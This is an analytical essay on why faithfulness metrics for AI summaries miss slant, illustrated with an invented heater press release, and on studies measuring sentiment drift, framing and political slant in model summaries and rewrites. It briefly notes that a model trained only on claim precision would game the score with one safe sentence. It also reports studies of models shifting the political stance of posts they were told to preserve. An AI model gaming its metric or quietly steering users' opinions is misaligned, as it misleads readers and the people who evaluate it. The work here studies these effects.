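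An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no special training. It receives the source, the summary and a set of instructions. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) publishes its instructions in full. The judge sees the source and one sentence of the summary, and must answer 1 if the source directly supports every factual claim in the sentence, or 0 if it doesn't or the case is doubtful. This is a strict test of facts, but the instructions also state that paraphrase is acceptable and "only factual content matters", so a judge that follows them should accept a loaded synonym.

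Developers usually validate a metric by comparing its scores with human labels. Zhang and colleagues found that these labels are less strict than the definition of faithfulness, under which one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. People often seem to pass a summary if most of it is sound. In one of four collections, 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful contained a sentence that all five LLM judges rejected. People checked 28 of these sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. In two of the other collections, the share of such summaries was only 2% and 7%. Still, if annotators overlook plain errors, agreement with their labels is poor evidence that a metric would detect subtler problems.

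### Two out of two

Claim checkers such as FActScore compute what could be called claim precision:

> Claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Each heater summary makes two main claims. The table checks them against the press release and the test report together.

| Summary | Claim | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93% of the company's heaters passed recent testing | Press release |
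| A | The company has begun a precautionary pause in sales | Press release |
| B | The company stopped selling the heater | Press release |
| B | 14 of 200 units failed in testing | Test report |

Both summaries score 100%, with two of two claims supported. Splitting the summaries into finer claims might add one that the pause is precautionary, or that sales stopped after the test. The scores would stay at 100% as long as the documents support the added claims.

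If the press release is the only source, Summary A still scores 2 out of 2, but Summary B drops to 1 out of 2. A developer who used this score to choose between them would publish the company's version, and one who used it as a training reward would train a model to favor the company's version.

The most obvious gap in claim precision is that it ignores what the summary omits. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. Its statements are all well supported, including that she was removed from the line of succession and declared illegitimate, but it never explains how she regained her place and became queen. An LLM judge that receives one sentence at a time can't detect such a gap because it doesn't have the rest of the summary.

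Brevity also helps a summary's score. *TrueBrief* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to extract and check statements, found that longer summaries tended to be less faithful, since they offer more chances for error. Very short ones can score well while conveying little. A model trained only to maximize precision would do best to write the one sentence least likely to be marked wrong, which in a summary about a company is often a sentence the company supplied.

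Evaluative words cause a different problem because they often can't be checked as true or false. FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a fact is "undebatable", and Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain specific, objective statements. They warn that the method may not suit writing with "intentional or implicit deception". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sets aside sentences with no factual content, such as "would you like to learn more?" But loaded words usually appear in sentences that also state facts. "The company has begun a precautionary pause in sales" is checked for support because it contains a fact, and if the source supports the pause, the word "precautionary" passes with it.

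Faithfulness metrics can catch some evaluative words. If the test report were the only source, a strict judge should reject "precautionary", which the report doesn't contain, and any phrase the model coined, such as "growing scandal". But the judge would reject these descriptions because they are missing from the source, and would accept them if the source used them. This is why slant adopted from a source passes so easily.

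Human annotators sometimes apply a better standard. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by the AI search engine Perplexity that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Five were subjective, and in several cases Perplexity had copied an opinion from Wikipedia. One was that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove as heroic as his characters'. Wikipedia had quoted this sentence from a Guardian writer. The annotators counted the missing attribution as an error, which is also the objection to Summary A.

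An automatic checker may well accept a summary's words if it finds the same words in the source. A strict entailment test would help in the Boseman case, because "a critic wrote that he was heroic" doesn't entail "he was heroic". It wouldn't help with the press release, where the company speaks for itself, so the source has no attribution for the summary to drop. There, the checker would have to identify the author as an interested source.

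Checking facts one at a time also doesn't measure the impression they create together. Xie and Ni, who built a system to correct errors in news summaries, warn that a rewrite can present an earnings surprise as a regulatory risk or a passing market fluctuation while each fact still appears supported. Their system makes the smallest edits it can, partly for this reason. In a test of retrieval systems, one fact-checker rated one-sided passages above ordinary ones, so selective but accurate text may even have an advantage.

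### When the reference is slanted

Metrics that rely on a reference summary can also fail because the reference itself may be slanted. Suppose a journalist working from the heater release had written this reference: "The company has begun a precautionary pause in sales." Summary A contains all nine of its words, while Summary B contains three ("the", "company" and "in"). ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words found in the summary, is therefore 100% for A and 33% for B.

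Now suppose the journalist had read the test report and written: "The company stopped sales after 14 of 200 heaters failed." Summary B shares eight of the ten words and Summary A only five, so B scores 80% and A scores 50%. Neither summary has changed, but the score is higher for the one whose slant matches the reference's.

This matters most in science, where researchers commonly use a paper's abstract as its reference summary. Authors have a stake in how their own results are presented. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues cite earlier studies that found biomedical abstracts that omitted harms, emphasized results selectively or drew conclusions stronger than the evidence. The spin that misled some cancer specialists came from abstracts of this kind. Treating such an abstract as the ideal summary would penalize a model for describing the same trial more soberly.

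Paraskevopoulou and colleagues used several metrics to score how well 10,000 author-written abstracts matched the articles they summarize. On AlignScore's scale from 0 to 1, the median abstract scored 0.63, and the lowest tenth scored below 0.47. The metrics also differed on which abstracts were good. Scores from G-Eval and FineSurE, which both use LLM judges, had a correlation of 0.52, and SummaC's scores barely correlated with those of any other metric.

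The same team then trained summarization models on the abstracts that scored best. These models outperformed models trained on random samples of the same size. The result is useful for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the selected abstracts contained less spin. The metrics give higher scores to abstracts that agree with the article, and an author who calls a treatment promising in the abstract has probably called it promising in the discussion section too. A slanted abstract can therefore score well because the article is slanted in the same way.

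Most current faithfulness metrics don't use reference summaries, which avoids the problem of slanted references but doesn't remove slant from the training data. A model that learned to summarize from millions of abstracts learned what to emphasize from the people who wrote them.

### Measuring what is missing

The natural reply is that precision was never meant to do the whole job, and that a second score can cover what it leaves out. The usual candidate is completeness:

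> Completeness = key facts that the summary covers ÷ all key facts

FineSurE can compute a score like this from a list of key facts. *TrueBrief* has an LLM judge rate completeness and averages that rating with faithfulness, so that a short, safe summary no longer automatically ranks highest.

For the heaters, a reasonable list of facts might be that the company tested 200 units, that 14 failed and that sales stopped. Summary A covers one of the three and Summary B covers all of them, so the completeness score reflects the omission, which the precision score did not.

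But suppose someone draws up the list of key facts from the press release: 93% passed, sales have paused, and the pause is precautionary. Summary A now scores 3 out of 3. Summary B scores 2 at most, and only if the judge works out 93% from 14 failures in 200. Choosing the key facts means choosing what to emphasize, so a source with a stake in the story can influence the list as easily as the summary. Averaging the scores can also let a high faithfulness score partly hide a serious omission.

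A metric can't avoid choosing which omissions to penalize by penalizing all of them. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained a model to rate two texts as similar if they contain the same facts, whatever their style. On a standard collection of news summaries, the model's similarity scores for summary and article had a correlation of 0.21 with experts' consistency ratings before this training and 0.02 after it. Adeola's explanation is that good summaries leave out most of the article, so a model that penalizes every missing fact may give them low scores. The training also taught the model to disregard style, which is one source of slant.

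*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses a different method, which tests for one chosen fact at a time. It assumes that a summary which reports a fact should fit the source less well once that fact is changed in the source. For example, if the source is a meeting transcript in which nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, the researchers change only that phrase, from "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds". They then use a language model to calculate how likely the same summary is given each version.

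The model writes nothing new. It assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the existing summary. For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, the method averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

> ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) × the sum of log *p*(each token, given *X* and the tokens before it)

It then subtracts the result for the altered source, *X*′:

> Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

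A summary that includes "nearly three quarters" should become less likely when that figure is replaced in the source, which gives a large Δ. One that includes only "a large share" fits both versions about equally well, so its Δ should be near zero. A small Δ is therefore evidence that the summary omitted the fact. The researchers use up to three replacements for each fact and average the results.

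The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included the chosen fact, and the other left it out or made it vague. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random summary of the second kind as more suspicious than a random one of the first. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four open models, while the best rival method scored 0.640. When the researchers assigned the altered sources to the wrong pairs, the scores fell almost to chance, so the method does respond to the chosen fact.

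The method also responds to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording, a version with one replacement per fact scored 0.591 to 0.624, down from 0.713 to 0.779. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction defects, but excluding them made little difference to the main result. The method worked best on quantities (0.888 with one replacement) and less well on qualifications (0.766) and the reasons for decisions (0.719). This makes it less useful for detecting slant, which often depends on a missing qualification or reason.

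In the heater example, a researcher could change the 14 failures in the test report to 40. Summary B should then become much less likely. Summary A's likelihood should change less, because its "93%" is still in the press release, and that small change would show that Summary A omits the failures. If the test report were the only source, the result could be misleading. A 93% pass rate follows from 14 failures in 200 but not from 40, so Summary A might also become much less likely, even though it doesn't report the failures.

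The larger limitation is that somebody has to choose which fact to check. Karkehabadi and colleagues put that choice outside the method's scope, so the method wouldn't help a person who never thought to ask about failures. Detecting an omission also doesn't establish slant, because Δ doesn't distinguish leaving out the 14 failures, which helps the company, from leaving out the model number, which helps nobody.

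### Scoring one-sidedness directly

A person can judge whose interests an omission serves. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) includes this judgment in a scoring scheme for AI summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized the records of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator read 51 of the summaries alongside their trial records and scored each from 1 to 3 on six points. The points included selective reporting, where 3 meant the summary balanced favorable and unfavorable findings and 1 meant a clear violation.

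The average score for selective reporting was 2.71, fairly close to the maximum of 3. The 51 summaries lost about 15 points in total, so between 8 and 15 of them had a problem. Williams still takes the score as a sign that the models tended to present results favorably. Unsupported claims were much more common, with an average score of 1.55. Only one person annotated the summaries, so we can't tell whether a second would have found the same ones one-sided.

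Williams also checked whether an entailment model could replace the annotator. The model gave each summary a contradiction score, which should be high if the summary conflicts with the trial record. This score correlated with the selective-reporting score (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.66). This correlation was the strongest of 18, so its true value is probably lower than the estimate. Williams concludes that contradiction scores are sensitive to one-sided reporting.

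The direction of the correlation is puzzling. A high selective-reporting score means a balanced summary, so the positive correlation implies more balanced summaries contradicted their records more, unless Williams reversed one of the scales. Perhaps the entailment model misclassified statements about harms or missing data as contradictions. Either way, the correlation is a weak basis for detecting selective reporting automatically.

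The human score is still the most direct measure of slant among these extensions, because the annotator looks for imbalance as well as gaps. But the annotator uses the trial record as the standard. If the sponsor's description of the trial in that record is already flattering, a summary can repeat it and appear balanced.

### Reactions to harmless rewording

If a metric's score changes with wording, it might reflect slant by accident. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) shows why such changes would be hard to interpret. The researchers used summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that should leave it just as faithful, including paraphrases, synonyms, simpler sentences and double negatives. The researchers then compared the scores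 of six metrics before and after.

Every metric's scores changed on some of the rewrites. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened summaries of legal judgments. MiniCheck's were among the most stable, but it had trouble with statements reworded as logically equivalent negations, similar to changing "93% passed" to "7% did not pass". No one checked all of the rewrites by hand, so a few may have introduced real errors.

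Scores also depended on how much of the source the metric received. For long documents, the researchers gave the metric only the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence. Adding two neighboring sentences on each side raised AlignScore's average for the unaltered legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. In the legal and fiction collections, most metrics gave lower scores to broad statements that drew on many parts of a document. A fair overview could therefore score lower than a narrow claim copied from one paragraph.

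So two differently worded summaries may get different scores for reasons unrelated to slant. Making the metrics more stable wouldn't solve this. Mujahid and colleagues count shortening a summary as a harmless edit, which is fair in a test of faithfulness because removing a true statement doesn't make the others false. But a metric that passed their test perfectly would ignore changes of wording and the loss of a caveat, which are two of the main ways to slant a summary.

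The extensions each cover part of the gap:

| Extension | Slant it can detect | Slant it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | Omission of a fact on the list, such as the 14 failures | Omission of facts that nobody listed, loaded words, order |
| *COVERAGE-TRACE* | Omission or blurring of one chosen fact | Slant that doesn't involve the chosen fact, and which side an omission favors |
| Williams's selective-reporting score | Favorable results crowding out unfavorable ones in the record | Flattering descriptions already in the record |

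Order and attribution remain the hardest to cover. Moving the halt in sales to the front of Summary A would not change its precision or completeness. Attribution would be easier to add than order. If the list of key facts included "the company describes the pause as precautionary" instead of "the pause is precautionary", a strict judge would mark Summary A down for leaving out whose description it was. But whoever wrote the list would first have to recognize "precautionary" as the company's characterization.

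## Comparing the slant of summaries with their sources

A checklist of key facts can show what a summary left out, but not which side it favors overall. Some researchers therefore measure slant directly, by scoring hundreds or thousands of summaries for sentiment, framing or political leaning and comparing the scores with a baseline. Several of these studies look for evaluative drift, a change between source and summary in how favorably the text presents something.

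### Sentiment before and after

Alessa and colleagues, who ran the shopping experiment, spent most of their study on drift. They had language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score, φ, is the share of summaries whose class differs from the source's:

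> φ = (1/*n*) × the sum of *d* over all *n* texts

Here *d* is 1 if the source and its summary fall into different classes and 0 if they fall into the same one.

Alessa and colleagues reported an average φ of 21.86% in the first version of their paper, posted in July 2025, and 26.42% in the version published that December. The later figure covers five families of models instead of three, so the increase doesn't mean that models got worse. The average depends a good deal on which models are included. The 21.86% is a plain average of eight results, from four models on two kinds of text. One of the eight, for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini on reviews, is 34.5%, and without it the average would be about 20%.

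φ also says nothing about direction. But the first version lists how many summaries moved from each class to each other class, and adding up those figures gives the totals below. "More favorable" includes criticism that became neutral, and "less favorable" includes praise that became neutral.

| Text | Model | Changed class (φ) | More favorable | Less favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
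| Reviews | Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Reviews | Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Reviews | Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| Interviews | GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Interviews | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Interviews | Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Interviews | Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo changed the class of 16% of the reviews with almost no net drift. Someone who read all 1,000 summaries would get roughly the right balance of praise and complaint, although many individual reviews would come across differently. Phi-3-mini was the exception, turning 21.2% of all reviews from positive to neutral. Alessa and colleagues conclude that models tend to play down praise. That may be partly because Amazon reviews are mostly favorable. The percentages are shares of all reviews, so a mostly positive collection leaves more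 room for shifts away from praise than toward it.

In every row, more than half of the changes were toward neutral. φ counts a dry summary of a gushing press release as a framing change, just like a gushing summary of a dry one, even though only the gushing summary adds slant.

Some of the changes probably come from classifier errors. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, with independent errors on the source and the summary, even perfect summaries would seem to change class in about 18% of cases, because only one of the two labels would be wrong. In practice, errors on a text and its summary would tend to coincide, which lowers that figure, but the formula does not correct for classifier errors. It also misses any drift within a class, such as a mild recommendation that becomes a rave.

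The same study measures selection by cutting each source into thirds and calculating how similar the summary is to each third. It does this with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning. A summary counts as biased toward the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeds its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. This happened in 10.12% of cases in the published version. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, such a summary would be more positive than the review. However, the test doesn't use the similarity to the final third, so a summary could leave out the complaint altogether and still not count as biased.

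Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of reducing these problems, and report that methods aimed at one specific problem can work. The simplest was to instruct the model to be an unbiased summarizer and not alter the sentiment. Another, called weighted summaries, condenses the beginning, middle and end separately and gives each about a third of the summary, which should stop the opening from dominating. A third method, meant to reduce changes in sentiment, makes the model less likely to choose words with negative associations.

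This last method looks risky because suppressing negative words could cause more negative texts to become neutral. In the interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo already made this change in 11.2% of the texts, while it made 8.6% more negative than their neutral sources. For the heater, the method would discourage the word "failed", which would favor the company.

The models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and Llama 3 and Phi-3 from 2024. According to UC San Diego, the published version also covers Gemma-3-27B-IT, a Google model from 2025.

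### Political posts after an AI edit

Rewriting is a simpler case than summarizing because the model doesn't need to leave anything out. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam used rewriting to measure whether models shift text in a particular direction (The Next Web, *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds*, 2026). In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics, or to draft posts from short arguments, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning.

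Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by how closely it resembled human-written texts on either side. If *x* is the score of the original and *y* the score of the edited version, the bias is

> β = *y* − *x*

The researchers used equal numbers of posts from each side, so an edit that only toned everyone down would raise opponents' scores and lower supporters' scores. These changes would largely cancel out in the average, but φ would count all of them.

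On average, Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved Twitter posts toward "in favor" on five of the six topics in a collection, and against atheism on the sixth. Other models mostly moved posts in similar directions. University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions the edits favored, and the death penalty among those they disfavored.

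The five favored topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which makes a purely political explanation unlikely. Polished posts may be more upbeat about whatever they discuss, but that can't explain the results for atheism or the death penalty. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models adopt a range of ideological viewpoints. The bias in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative, so the score does respond to ideology. It is harder to establish whether a score of zero marks a neutral edit, because the classifiers were trained on human writing and may misclassify text in the models' style.

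Asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for this test. The opinions models expressed when asked directly had a correlation of only 0.41 with the bias in their edits. On atheism, the models expressed favorable opinions but slanted their edits against it.

Each shift is small, so the researchers also modeled what would happen if many people on a social network used the same tool. In their simplest version, everyone repeatedly averages their original opinion with the edited opinions of the people they follow. λ is the weight on the original opinion, and the AI's edit moves each opinion a fraction (1 − *m*) of the way toward a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's one-time bias multiplied by

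> (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6, so a bias of 4 points on a 100-point scale would become a shift of more than 6. In simulations on a real map of Twitter connections, with edits modeled on those made by gemma-3-12b-it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-time bias. Because the opinions were simulated, this shows that drift could spread this way but doesn't show that it has.

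Instructions from a platform can also add slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the Grok model adds context to posts, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They used GPT-5.4 to judge which side each added claim supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post, and in the researchers' fitted model the share was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed one of X's four guidelines, which calls for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. Someone using only a drift score would have attributed the whole difference to Grok.

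Telling a model to leave the content alone may not stop it from changing the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that models asked to correct only the grammar of essays people had written in 2021 still changed the essays' meaning significantly. In a separate experiment, heavy use of AI led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Such a shift misrepresents a writer who has an opinion, even though it favors neither side.

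### Human summaries as the baseline

Researchers have been comparing AI summaries with human ones for longer. In *NeuS* (2022), Lee, Bang and colleagues aimed to produce neutral summaries of slanted news. They collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of American news outlets. Each set has a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist report on the same event, plus a summary that AllSides's experts wrote to be neutral. In one set, the left-leaning headline said Trump had ordered a "hold" on military aid to Ukraine, while the right-leaning one said the aid was "stalled" over corruption concerns.

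Lee and colleagues measure framing word by word. They discard every word that also appears in the expert summary. From the rest, they keep the words that a published list rates as clearly positive or negative, and add up their arousal ratings, which reflect how strong a feeling each word evokes. To test the measure, they asked annotators which summary in each of 50 pairs was more biased, recruiting from outside the United States to limit the influence of party loyalty. The measure matched the majority's choice in 80% of the pairs.

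Discarding the experts' words is sensible, because a report of a terrorist attack will sound negative even when it is neutral. But the result then depends on the experts' wording, much as a ROUGE score depends on its reference. The use of arousal is a bigger problem, because a company in trouble usually prefers soothing words to exciting ones, and the measure would probably barely register a soothing phrase like "precautionary pause".

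Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) pursued nearly the opposite goal in *P3Sum*, a summarizer designed to preserve the perspective of a news article's author. *Left, Right, or Center?* cites it as evidence that ordinary training can let a summary drift from the author's stance. When summarizing the heater release, a system with the earlier goal should remove "precautionary", while one with P3Sum's goal should keep it. P3Sum's goal is clearly better for an editorial, which is meant to express the author's opinion. For a press release, attribution would serve both goals, since "what the company calls a precautionary pause" preserves the company's perspective without endorsing it.

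*Frame In, Frame Out* (FIFO) also uses human summaries, but it measures how often summaries carry any frame at all. Pastorino and Moosavi gathered 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, along with the human-written summaries of the same articles for comparison. Three OpenAI models labeled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. "Framed" means that the summary presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, whether by evaluative wording, selective emphasis or assigning blame.

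An expert in framing analysis then labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful ones. Cohen's kappa between the experts and the jury was 0.616. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The paper's figures imply that the jury agreed with the experts on about 81% of labels, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Disagreement on roughly one label in five is enough to affect comparisons between systems that differ only modestly.

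Pastorino and Moosavi correct for the jury's errors. Of the summaries that the jury called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. Of those that the jury called not framed, the experts considered 16.3% framed after all. The corrected rate therefore counts each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If the jury labels 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

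> 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163 = 0.467 + 0.065 ≈ 53%

which happens to match the published rate for human summaries of political news.

The formula can only give rates between 16.3% and 77.8%, even for a system that framed none of its summaries or one that framed all of them. The correction also assumes that a given jury label is equally likely to be correct for every system, which can't be exactly true. Suppose the jury catches 80% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 20% of the others, roughly the rates estimated from the 320 labels. If a system actually frames 10% of its summaries, the jury would flag 26%, and the corrected rate would be 32%. If another frames 80%, the jury would flag 68% and the corrected rate would be 58%, so a true gap of 70 points would shrink to 26.

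So the correction is reasonable for the whole collection but compresses the differences between systems. If the jury also makes different kinds of mistakes on different systems, it could create differences that don't exist. This is a realistic worry, because Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that badly written summaries may lack the structure needed to detect a frame. Correcting each system separately would need many more expert labels, since 320 labels is about 12 per system.

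Human summaries carried a frame most often in political news (about 53%) and least often in health and science (31%). Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many exceeded it in health and science. The health and science result deserves more attention than the politics one because readers of health news may not expect an interpretation. Small models often fell below the human rate, perhaps because they write less well.

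Training seems to affect framing more than model size does. Systems trained on the BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their untuned counterparts. Within a family of models, larger versions had slightly lower rates, although large models as a group had higher rates than small ones. Summary length may also contribute. Framed summaries averaged 147 words and the others 83. The human summaries are single sentences, so longer model summaries have more room for a frame. The correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), which suggests that length explains only some of the difference.

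Most of the 27 systems, including BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3, are now of historical interest. Even the strongest, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are several generations behind current models.

### Placing summaries on a political scale

*Left, Right, or Center?* tests nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, though these three date from 2025 and have successors. The models summarized 1,000 news articles, with equal numbers labeled left, center and right under AllSides's scheme. Each model wrote four summaries of every article: one meant to be faithful, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labeled the summaries without seeing the articles.

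| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |

In the "Faithful" column, a summary counts as correct if its label matches the article's. In the other columns, its label must match the slant the prompt requested. Most of the errors were summaries that Gemini labeled as center. The paper concludes that models drift toward centrist framing, perhaps because of cautious safety training.

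Most of the apparent drift in faithful summaries was already present as disagreement between Gemini and AllSides over the full articles. Gemini's labels for its own faithful summaries were right 43.5% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. It also labeled 12,000 full articles in the first stage of the study, and its kappa there implies that it matched AllSides on only about 47% of them. Either Gemini misreads articles or the AllSides labels are a poor guide to a single article's wording. Gemini also tended to call full articles centrist, so its labeling may account for some of the apparent drift toward the center. A better test would compare Gemini's label for each article with its label for the summary of that article.

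The deliberately slanted summaries help check the judge. Gemini recognized nearly all of Grok's left-leaning ones, so it can detect strong slant. But this report is about slight slant in accurate summaries, which is much harder to detect. The scores for faithful summaries are too close to rank the models, because with 1,000 summaries each, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance.

Deliberately slanted summaries can also serve as the scale itself. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had four models write Democratic, Republican and default summaries of 20,344 articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They then tested how well a classifier could tell the default summaries from each partisan set, and subtracted one result from the other:

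> *P* = (success at telling Democratic from default) − (success at telling Republican from default)

If the classifier succeeded 80% of the time with Democratic summaries and 84% with Republican ones, *P* would be −4 points, meaning the default summaries were more like the Democratic ones. The average *P* was negative on all five issues, from −2.05 points on LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 on gun control. In the paper's example, the default summary of an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at New Mexico schools included a call for stricter gun laws, almost word for word like the Democratic version.

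That summary was not neutral, but *P* can also be negative for other reasons. If a model exaggerates more when it imitates Republicans, its Republican summaries will be easier to tell from its default ones, even if the default ones are balanced. The articles may also lean one way. The models tested (LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and PaLM-2) all date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

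A balanced set of articles removes some of the doubt about the sources. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, grouped news articles by event and kept only events with coverage from left, center and right outlets. They gave each group to 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, all from 2024 and 2025, and scored the combined summaries in five ways:

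| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Neutralisation | The share of sentences with neutral sentiment |
| Equal Fairness | The gap between the most and least common political leaning among the summary's sentences |
| Ratio Fairness | The summary's mix of leanings and the mix among the articles |
| Entity Coverage | The people, places and organizations in the articles and those in the summary |
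| Entity Sentiment Similarity | Sentiment toward the two most frequent entities in the articles and in the summary |

Equal Fairness and Ratio Fairness define balance differently and often conflict. If six of ten articles come from the left, two from the center and two from the right, a summary that keeps this mix does well on Ratio Fairness and badly on Equal Fairness, while a summary with equal shares does the reverse. Choosing between the measures requires a judgment about whether a summary should reflect the coverage or balance it.

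No model did best on everything, but medium-sized models (Gemma 12B, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B) had the best overall results in their families. Four prompts asking for fairness had mixed effects, and none much changed sentiment toward people and organizations, the measure closest to slant for or against a party. All three families also covered fewer entities when given such prompts. Asking for balance may therefore increase omission, perhaps because leaving out a disputed detail is an easy way to make a summary look fair.

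Huang and colleagues report that their models underrepresented centrist views and overrepresented partisan ones, while *Left, Right, or Center?* found drift toward the center. The studies used different tasks, models, and ways of measuring slant. Huang and colleagues used a small classifier that labeled individual sentences for one measure and whole summaries for another, while the other study relied on Gemini. Neither result is firm enough to establish which way summaries drift, because the findings conflict and were measured differently.

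### Inherited and introduced slant

These studies measure either how much the slant changes from source to summary or the slant of the summary alone. Each approach gives the same result for two importantly different situations. The table shows the results each would give for a company announcement if it worked perfectly.

| Source | Summary | Change from the source | Label on the summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
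| Neutral | Neutral | None | Not slanted |
| Neutral | Flattering | Yes | Slanted |
| Flattering | Neutral | Yes | Not slanted |
| Flattering | Flattering | None | Slanted |

The last row is Summary A of the heater release. φ would not distinguish it from the first row, where neither the source nor the summary is slanted. FIFO would label Summary A framed, but it would give the same label to the summary in the second row, where the model added flattery that was not in the source.

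Using both scores would separate all four rows. Alessa and colleagues already have a class for every source and every summary, so they could report how many flattering sources had flattering summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi would have to label the BBC articles too, and could then calculate how often systems frame an article that has no frame. Labeling the articles would be difficult because a long article may contain several competing frames, and a summary can introduce slant by keeping only one.

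Even together, the two scores would not show whether a summary repeats a flattering description as fact or attributes it to someone. To measure that, a researcher would have to find the description in the source and then check whether the summary attributes it to whoever gave it.

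## Whether models repeat their source's spin

Researchers can measure how much of a source's slant a model passes on by using matched pairs, which psychologists also use to test human readers. They have the model summarize both versions in each pair under the same instructions, then compare the summaries.

### How much of the difference comes through

Suppose the heater company's release says that 186 of 200 heaters passed and calls the halt in sales a "precautionary pause." A plainer release says that 14 of 200 failed and that the company has stopped sales. Readers rate how favorable each text is to the company, from 0 to 10. All the numbers here are invented.

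| Text | Flattering version | Plain version | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release itself | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Model 1's summary of it | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Model 2's summary of it | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |

The share of the difference that came through in Model 1's summaries is

> (7 − 4) ÷ (8 − 3) = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

At 0%, the model would write equally favorable summaries whichever release it received. At 100%, the summaries would differ in favorability as much as the releases do, and above 100% they would differ more.

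Model 2 also scores 60%, although each of its summaries is two points more favorable to the company than Model 1's. This difference appears only in the averages, so a study should report them too. The averages don't measure distance from neutrality, because the midpoint between two releases isn't necessarily neutral.

The percentage becomes unreliable when the two releases have similar ratings. An error of half a point in one summary's rating changes the result by 10 percentage points if the releases are 5 points apart, and by 50 if they are 1 point apart. Models also word their summaries differently from one run to the next, so researchers need several summaries of each release to distinguish slant from random variation.

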